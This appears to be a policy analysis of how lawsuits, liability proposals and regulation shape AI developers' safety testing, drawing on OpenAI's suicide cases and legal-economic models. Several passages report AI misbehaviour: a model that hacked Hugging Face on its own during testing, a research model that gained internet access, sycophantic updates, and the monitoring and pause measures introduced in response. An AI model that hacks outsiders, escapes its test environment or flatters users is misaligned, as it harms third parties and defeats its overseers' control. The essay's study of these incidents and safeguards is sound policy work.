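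The suit may well have hastened these tests, but OpenAI had started earlier. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said that more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would help evaluate its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It had already described its work with those physicians on 4 August, three weeks before the suit, and said they were helping it evaluate multi-turn conversations. OpenAI also said that GPT-5 had already reduced sycophancy and emotional reliance, Fortune reports.

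OpenAI came under government pressure between the suit and the October announcement. On 11 September the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI, to explain how they tested and monitored their chatbots for harm to children. Adam's father and Megan Garcia testified to the Senate five days later. Their lawsuits had helped draw attention to the issue, so a suit could have affected OpenAI by adding to government pressure, even if the company did not fear damages.

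In *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), OpenAI discussed the lawsuits and said that it was developing evaluations that simulate long conversations about mental health. These tests address the weakness that the lawsuits describe, so they are better evidence that the lawsuits influenced testing than a general promise to test more would be. But OpenAI could have learned of the weakness from ordinary use.

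### Did developers without such suits do the same?

Comparing with another developer should help separate the effect of the suits from general progress. Google is a poor choice because Garcia had sued it too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was not publicly known to face a suit of this kind in 2025.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Raine suit | GPT-4o's system card (2024) left emotional reliance for further study; GPT-5's (August 2025) had sycophancy scores | Claude Opus 4's system card (May 2025) covered sycophancy |
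| After the suit | October 2025: tests for emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies | December 2025: results for suicide and self-harm, including long conversations |

In the December results, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 per cent of its longer test conversations, up from 56 per cent for Opus 4.1, released in August. Anthropic faced no such suit, but it published similar tests within two months of OpenAI. If it would have done so even if no developer had been sued, the suits may have added little.

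Anthropic is not a proper comparison group because the Raine suit affected it too. Its managers read the same news, and any lawyer could see that a similar claim against Anthropic was possible. Much of the effect of a first lawsuit may therefore fall on firms that nobody has sued, and comparing OpenAI with Anthropic misses the effect they share.

System cards are also an imperfect record of testing, because a developer may run a test for years before it publishes the results. Anthropic says it has tested its models for sycophancy since 2022. A new section in a card may show only that the company has become more willing to discuss the subject.

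### Months, a week, or days

Developers have added new tests, but reports suggest that they have also shortened the time spent on testing. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled his safety team in 2024 and squeezed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. It quotes an employee who said that OpenAI had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. No court has ruled on the allegation.

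Cristina Criddle's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (*Financial Times*, April 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

That explanation is plausible for some tests. A computer can run thousands of conversations in an hour, so a week of automated testing in 2025 may have covered more than a month of manual work in 2022. But the only testers who noticed anything odd about the flattering update were people talking to the model, and their work is much harder to speed up. Outside testers also need time to work out what to look for.

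Both reports cover the period before anyone had sued OpenAI over a suicide, so they can't show how those suits affected testing time. They do suggest that competition was pushing OpenAI to shorten its testing. Garcia's suit against Character.AI had been public for six months when the *Financial Times* reported the cuts, and it evidently hadn't prevented them.

It is unclear whether testing takes longer now. OpenAI's account of its launch process lists the kinds of test but not how long they take, and there seems to be no public figure for its late-2026 models. New kinds of test don't prove that testing takes longer, because a company can add them and still finish sooner.

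### Two pauses in 2026

In July 2026 an OpenAI model hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, on its own. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also introduced automated monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity during training or evaluation. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

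OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical. Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they did not always behave as their developers intended. Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

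A second incident followed within weeks, when a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains such models without any live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for ways out. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The August procedure could take an hour to reach that order, so deciding whether an alarm is real may still cause much of the delay.

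The November document also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now reviews a model before researchers pass it to other staff, and again before release. Safety cases could change testing more than another set of questions would. Under the 2025 routine, a model could launch if it passed the existing tests. If staff have to argue that the evidence is sufficient, a reviewer can object that nobody has tested for sycophancy. This works only if the reviewer thinks of the missing test and can delay the launch.

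After-sale remedies explain little of this. OpenAI had not sold the September research model, so there was no product to recall and no customer to compensate. The most obvious cause of the second pause is the company's own alarm. But the Hugging Face hack had an outside victim, and more than a dozen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about it, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. OpenAI also had legal duties by then. In May 2026 it had published a framework explaining how its safety practices matched new requirements in California and the European Union, and said some of those practices went further.

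After the pauses, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, mostly over its safety claims and harm to children. They allege that it has rushed from one model to the next with too little safety testing. They also cite the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

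Testing a capable AI agent can harm outsiders, which is rarely a risk when testing a steering hinge. Iowa's claim raises the problem that liability might lead a developer to isolate its tests or run fewer of them. Isolation makes an accident less likely, but the developer can't see how a model would behave on real websites if it has no internet access. The developer may then learn about some dangers only after release.

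### A suit to stop development

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the complaint cites cyberattacks and other harmful acts by AI systems, as well as the companies' warnings that their technology could one day destroy humanity.

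The groups are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. They want the court to treat several practices as unlawful, including developing superintelligence and self-improving AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). No court had ruled and no defendant had responded by the following day.

OpenAI's September pause ended six weeks before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused it. The suit's effect on future testing would depend on what a court ordered. An outright ban on new models would leave developers with no new models to test. An order that let a company resume development once it had shown that its models were safe would resemble approval before sale, and would give companies a strong reason to collect evidence. The filing alone may make executives more careful about what they publish, if they see their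 own warnings quoted in the complaint.

### Timing as evidence

OpenAI's changes came after different kinds of pressure, and usually after more than one.

| Change in OpenAI's testing | Announced | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy tests before launch | 2 May 2025 | Users' complaints and the withdrawal of the update |
| Sycophancy scores in a system card | 7 August 2025 | The same episode |
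| Wider mental-health tests | 27 October 2025 | Work with physicians, then the Raine suit and a federal inquiry |
| Simulated long conversations | 27 February 2026 | About a dozen suits |
| Alarms and pauses during training and evaluation | 18 August 2026 | The Hugging Face hack, with many suits pending |
| Safety cases and release reviews | November 2026 | A second incident, then suits by eight more states |

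Such timing is weak evidence of cause. Six changes in about 18 months is an average of one every three months. If they had come at random at that rate, there would be about a 49 per cent chance (1 − e^(−2/3)) of at least one in the two months after any given lawsuit. The October 2025 tests are stronger evidence because they dealt with the subject of the suit, but press coverage, the federal inquiry and OpenAI's own physicians also dealt with that subject.

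The cases show that a developer can add tests without a lawsuit, as OpenAI did in May 2025, and that suits over harm did not stop it from adding more. We can't tell from them how much OpenAI would have tested if nobody could sue. All six changes also come from OpenAI, which was chosen because its failures were public.

Better evidence may come from the lawsuits. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that the plaintiffs in the combined California cases will ask for OpenAI's internal safety evaluations and red-teaming records. Those files could show how many days each test took, and whether staff had proposed the mental-health tests before August 2025. If OpenAI settles first, as Character.AI did, the files may never become public.

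## What would AI liability proposals do to model evaluation?

The suits against OpenAI mostly rely on rules that courts developed for other products. Several legislators and scholars want new rules for AI, and many of them hope these would make developers put more work into model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do and how it behaves. Senators from both parties argued at a September 2026 hearing that liability would give AI companies more reason to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Nobody has yet seen how AI developers respond to any of these rules, so predictions are based on theory and on experience with cars, drugs and older software.

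### Who would pay, and for what

The European Union is furthest ahead. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and imposes strict liability for defects, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. In September 2025, US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, in July 2026.

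Two legal scholars disagree about which liability rule should apply to AI. In the forthcoming article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI, backed by punitive damages. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but extend it to some financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a human wrongdoer.

Other proposals would create safe harbours, rules that protect a firm from some liability if it meets stated conditions. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would shield developers from some claims if they published information about their models. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025) proposes shielding developers that a private body has certified.

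| Proposal | Who pays | For what harm | Main defence | Evaluations in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The maker, or a firm selling under its own brand | Injury to people, and damage to private property and data | Nobody could have discovered the defect at the time | Careful testing is no defence in itself |
| Model state bill | Developer, distributors and users, jointly | Harm that state product liability law covers | Somebody else substantially altered the model | Good tests help, and missing records hurt |
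| AI LEAD Act | Developer, and sometimes the user | Injury, property damage, financial loss and distress | Reasonable care, for design and warnings | Good tests help with most claims |
| Weil's strict liability | Developer | All harm, plus punitive damages | Almost none | Testing pays only if it prevents harm |
| Expanded negligence | A careless developer | Injury, and some financial and emotional harm | Reasonable care | Good tests help, but ignored warnings hurt |
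| RISE Act | The doctor, lawyer or other professional using the AI | Harm to the professional's clients | The developer published the required documents | Publishing brings protection, whatever the scores |
| Ball's safe harbour | The customer who misused the model | Harm from misuse | A valid certificate | Passing the audit brings protection |

Since OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, new American proposals have focused on AI agents. A bill from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking by their agents (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). A draft by Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Congress has passed none of these bills. Hawley's support for regulation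 puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call (*Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026).

### Product liability and the test record

The model state bill covers evaluation in the most detail. A court deciding whether a model was defective would have to consider whether the developer's tests were reasonable in scope, rigour and independence. For example, it would ask whether the testers who attacked the safeguards had enough time and access, whether the developer tested its shutdown controls in realistic conditions, and whether it repeated the tests after a major change.

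The developer would have to keep its test results for six years, along with records of any decision to release a model despite known risks. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume they would have counted against it. The bill would therefore reduce the advantage of not knowing about a danger, because failing to test or to keep records could hurt the developer in court.

When OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, for example, its launch process had no test for sycophancy. Under the bill, a user harmed by the update could point to that gap and argue that other developers already tested for the problem. Developers would probably copy one another's tests quickly, since it is hard to call a problem unforeseeable when a competitor has published a test for it. Copying alone wouldn't protect them, because under the bill a product can be defective even if it follows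 the state of the art.

The bill could still discourage some evaluations. It defines a frontier model partly by whether the model could cause death, serious injury or major disruption if it operated without human control. A developer's own test of dangerous capabilities may be the best evidence that its model meets this definition. Developers could also respond to the extra liability by releasing fewer models, as medical device makers did when they faced large groups of lawsuits.

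Under the EU directive, a developer can't escape liability by showing that it tested carefully. It can argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a developer gains nothing by skipping a test that was available to the industry. Being the first to find a new kind of danger helps a developer only if it can then fix the danger.

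Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay for injuries even if it was not at fault, but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). JPMorgan, for example, leaves its customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. A developer therefore has more reason to test whether its agent gives dangerous medical advice than whether it might empty a bank account.

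It also covers only individual claimants and products that have reached the market. Hugging Face, which the model attacked during OpenAI's testing, would probably have no claim under it. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have raised the question of who pays for harm during testing.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have filled some of the gaps, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). One Green member wanted the rules to cover testing and development too. The centre-right replied that the EU's existing AI Act was enough.

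### A $200 billion harm and a $5 billion developer

A firm that can't pay for all the harm it may cause has too little reason to prevent the part it can't pay for. This is called the judgment-proof problem, and it could be severe for AI. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety regimes, and evaluations would presumably be a large part of each.

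Without any regime, the chance of the catastrophe is 2 per cent. The basic regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. Under strict liability, this reduction saves the developer 1 per cent of its $5 billion, or $50 million, so it adopts the regime. The advanced regime costs $40 million more and cuts the chance to 0.5 per cent. This would save society $1 billion on average but the developer only $25 million, so the developer stops at the basic regime.

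A negligence rule can give a better result because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose courts treat anything less than the advanced regime as careless. For each regime, the table shows its cost plus the damages the developer should expect, and its cost plus the harm society should expect.

| Safety regime | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's cost, strict liability | Developer's cost, negligence | Society's cost |
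|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100m | $100m | $4,000m |
| Basic ($10m) | 1% | $60m | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced ($50m) | 0.5% | $75m | $50m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive ($200m) | 0.1% | $205m | $200m | $400m |

Under negligence, the advanced regime becomes the developer's cheapest choice. Ramakrishnan adds that the company's lawyers could then tell managers that better testing might save the company from bankruptcy, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

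Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability would also encourage the comprehensive regime, but on these figures the incentive is too weak. If courts required that regime, complying would cost the developer $200 million, while adopting the basic regime and risking bankruptcy would have an expected cost of $60 million.

The developer also has to be fairly confident that a court will recognise its care. The advanced regime is worthwhile only if it gives the developer at least a 60 per cent chance of winning. With an even chance, the developer's expected cost would be $62.5 million, and it would go back to the basic regime.

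This is a problem for another of Ramakrishnan's proposals. Under it, when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as stealing or encouraging a suicide, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A judge might even require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The rule would help victims who can't afford a long investigation. But Ramakrishnan accepts that it might leave the developer only a small chance of escaping liability, and in this example a small chance would not justify the cost of the advanced regime.

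Negligence also has an effect on evaluation that is easier to observe, because claimants have to investigate how the developer tested its model, and their findings can embarrass the company. Under strict liability they have less need to investigate. Ramakrishnan doubts the difference would be large, because evidence of recklessness also increases damages, and the families suing OpenAI have already made detailed allegations about rushed tests.

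### Weil's reply

In *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms* (2026), Weil objects that negligence law cannot deal with the most worrying failures, in which a model behaves in ways that nobody knows how to predict or prevent. A court could not identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, so a developer that tested the model carefully before release would owe nothing.

Ramakrishnan answers that the release itself can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court held in 2014 that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. In every case Ramakrishnan found, the developer defended itself by saying it had taken reasonable precautions, and none called its model's behaviour unpredictable. Ramakrishnan is probably right about the law, but a jury may find it hard to decide whether anyone should have released a model that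 hundreds of millions of people use.

Weil proposes to address the judgment-proof problem with punitive damages for smaller incidents, where the developer can afford to pay. These damages would apply when a modest accident shows that the developer had risked a much larger one, even if the developer wasn't malicious or reckless.

In the example above, after the basic regime there is a 1 per cent chance of $195 billion in harm that the developer can't pay for, an average of $1.95 billion. Suppose there is also a 50 per cent chance that the same weakness will cause a minor incident first, such as a small cyberattack. If a court awarded $3.9 billion in punitive damages for the minor incident, the developer would bear that $1.95 billion on average. If the advanced regime halved the chance of both events, it would save the developer an average of $975 million in punitive damages and $25 million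 in ordinary ones. This could restore the developer's incentive, because its total saving would equal the $1 billion that society gains.

This works only if minor incidents are common. If the chance of one were below 39 per cent, the punitive damages would have to exceed the developer's $5 billion. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. A $3.9 billion award for an incident that did $10 million of damage would be 390 times the compensation, so legislation alone might not be enough to permit it.

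AI liability proposals could encourage or discourage evaluation. A developer would gain a great deal from any test that helped it remove a dangerous weakness. But a court would need to estimate the catastrophic risk to set punitive damages, and much of the evidence would come from the developer's own evaluations. A developer that could not remove the weakness might therefore prefer not to estimate the risk, and would have a strong reason to hide minor incidents.

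Strict liability could also suppress useful releases. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that American law already has a suitable category, which courts use for activities such as blasting with explosives. Ramakrishnan replies that the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself may be abnormally dangerous, but a model that only finds flaws in complicated code is also useful to defenders. A developer that had to pay for every attack but could not charge for every attack prevented might withhold a model that would make most people safer. Henry and colleagues' model gives the same result for products with wide public benefits.

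Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists two more drawbacks of strict liability. It could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses, presumably because a developer liable for a customer's mistakes would want to control the work.

### Insurance and shared bills

Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to pay damages. In Ramakrishnan's example, $3 billion of cover would raise the amount at stake from $5 billion to $8 billion. Cutting the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point would then reduce the combined expected losses of the developer and its insurer by $40 million, which equals the extra cost of the advanced regime. The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and cuts the chance by a further 0.4 points, so $37.5 billion would have to be at stake to cover its extra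 cost.

The developer would run the extra tests only if its premium depended on them. Insurers might then scrutinize model evaluations. If they charged every developer the same, as they nearly did with manufacturers in the 1970s, the developer would have less reason to test than before. Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles mention in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

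The judgment-proof problem already affects smaller AI firms. Kahn's October 2026 newsletter reports that Character.AI, which agreed in January to settle the Garcia suit, has filed for bankruptcy. Whatever the reason for the filing, people with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what they are owed.

Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe, as American law requires nuclear operators to do. If an accident costs more than the insurance on the reactor where it happened, the operators of the other reactors contribute. Suppose ten AI developers each agreed to pay up to $5 billion for a catastrophe caused by any of them. The careless developer would still save only $25 million by adopting the advanced regime, but the other nine would together save $225 million. They would have good reason to insist on seeing its evaluations, and even to pay for them.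 They might also use safety as an excuse to keep out new competitors.

The model state bill spreads liability along the supply chain instead. If the developer of a defective AI model went bankrupt, a hospital that used the model could have to pay for all the harm the hospital helped cause. Large customers might therefore ask for test results before signing a contract. The bill also cancels the contract terms that developers often include to make customers cover the developer's liability.

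### Shields for developers

The RISE Act takes the opposite approach by leaving liability with the professionals who use a model. If a doctor relied on a model's bad advice, the patient could sue the doctor. The patient could not sue the developer if it had published the model's specification, which sets out how the model should behave, and a model card, which describes the model and its test results. This protection would not cover recklessness or fraud.

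*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses this choice. In its model, an expert such as a doctor asks an AI system whether to attempt a risky treatment. The developer can spend money to make the system more accurate, for example by testing it on new data, but the doctor can't see how much the developer has spent. The doctor can check the answer, but this takes effort and catches only some of the errors.

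If only the doctor is liable, the developer spends nothing extra on accuracy. It doesn't pay for mistakes, and it can't charge more for an improvement that the doctor doesn't see. If the developer is liable, it keeps improving the system until the cost of a little more accuracy reaches

chance that the treatment is harmful × harm ÷ 2.

The harm is divided by two because an unreliable answer is no better than a coin toss and recommends the treatment half the time. If the treatment is harmful in 60 per cent of cases and the harm is $100,000, one more percentage point of accuracy saves the developer $300 per patient. If doctors check the answers and catch 80 per cent of the errors, the saving falls to $60, so better human supervision can make the developer less careful.

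Making the developer liable also has a drawback, because doctors who don't have to pay damages may check less. De Chiara and colleagues find, however, that some doctors check more or avoid the AI altogether because they care about their reputations. The researchers conclude that user liability is better only when it makes users check and those checks are essential. The case for developer liability gets stronger as the technology becomes more reliable.

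On this analysis, the RISE Act would reduce evaluation if doctors learned nothing from the model card. If the card gave results that doctors could compare between products, the developer could charge more for accuracy and would have a reason to test even without liability. The bill requires disclosure but sets no minimum score, so its effect depends largely on whether developers report the same tests.

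Ball's safe harbour sets a stronger condition, which is certification by a private body that a government would license and supervise. These bodies would set the standards, and developers could choose whether to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. A developer would probably run every test on the certifier's list, because without that protection it could face large claims.

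An AI developer shielded from liability by passing a certifier's audit would have less reason to run any other test, like medical device makers after the *Riegel* ruling. But device makers have to satisfy a single regulator, whereas certifiers that compete for customers could be tempted to make their audits easier. The government's power to withdraw a certifier's licence would discourage this only if the government checked the audits itself.

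### Releasing to a few users first

Guerreiro and colleagues argue that even a rich developer may respond too weakly to liability because it honestly believes its AI systems are safer than other people think. In their model, the developer either releases a system to everybody or beta tests it on a limited group. It then decides whether to expand the release or withdraw the system.

Suppose the system is worth $100 to each user, and society expects each use to do $150 of harm to other people. The developer expects only $80 of harm, so even if it must pay for all of it, it expects a profit of $20 per user and releases the system to everybody without a trial. Charging the developer in advance for the expected harm doesn't solve the problem in practice, because the right charge depends on what the developer believes, and it would have a reason to lie about that.

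A less optimistic developer would run a trial, but the trial would be too large. The best number of users in the trial is

κ × (αΛN ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ.

Here N is the whole population, κ is the number of users that guarantees useful information, and α measures how quickly a trial becomes more informative as it grows. Λ measures the expected benefit of the information against the expected harm of exposing more people.

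A trial on real users can harm them and others, so more testing isn't always better. If N is 100 million, κ is 1 million, α is 0.5 and society puts Λ at 0.01, the best trial has 250,000 users. A more optimistic developer that puts Λ at 0.016 would choose 640,000.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the solution is for a regulator to require a trial, limit its size and decide from the results whether the developer may release the system widely. This works whatever the developer believes, even if it could not pay for all the harm. But they judge the outcome by society's beliefs, which the regulator shares, and they assume that everyone sees the results. A regulator that was too fearful would block good systems, and the trial would not serve its purpose if the developer could hide bad results. The trial must also be reversible. A developer can't recall a model's weights once it has published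 them, so it would have to run the trial on its own servers first.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 as a real example. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026).

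The sequence resembles the model's two stages, but no regulator chose the users or judged the results. The first users were also trying to secure their own software, so their use could reveal little about what criminals would do with the AI model. A developer will sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as this one did, but one that cares less about its reputation or has a competitor about to launch might not.

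### Duties before release

Laws can also require evaluation directly. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. They must report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Both laws cover dangers such as a model carrying out a cyberattack by itself.

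The developer chooses most of the tests under both laws, and the fines are small. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for a violation, a fortieth of the extra cost of the advanced regime in Ramakrishnan's example. The laws will therefore probably make developers publish more evaluations rather than run much longer ones. They could have a larger effect through the courts, because a claimant can use a developer's published promise to run a test as evidence of carelessness if the developer skips it. That risk could also lead developers to promise less.

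OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face hack, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also supports evaluations by public institutions before release. A developer that already runs such tests loses little if its competitors have to run them too.

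Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants compulsory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Amodei's plan comes closest to the approval rules that most clearly increased testing elsewhere, such as the FDA's limits on heart risk for diabetes drugs. It would probably have a comparable effect if the government specified which tests a model must pass. A waiting period alone would give evaluators more time, but a developer could simply wait without running any new tests.

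The White House's accord with AI companies is voluntary, according to the headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed under the accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

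The companies may therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check. An audit of internal controls can show that a company ran the tests it planned, but it may not show that the plan left out an important test.

A Senate draft from September 2026 would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the senators were considering whether the commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps.

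A developer that had to produce such proof could not rely on ignorance, and the government could act before anybody was hurt or the developer ran out of money. But the draft would also override state AI laws. If those laws included SB 53, the RAISE Act and any state version of the model liability bill, developers could lose several reasons to evaluate their models, and the strength of the new reason would depend on how often the commerce secretary asked for proof.
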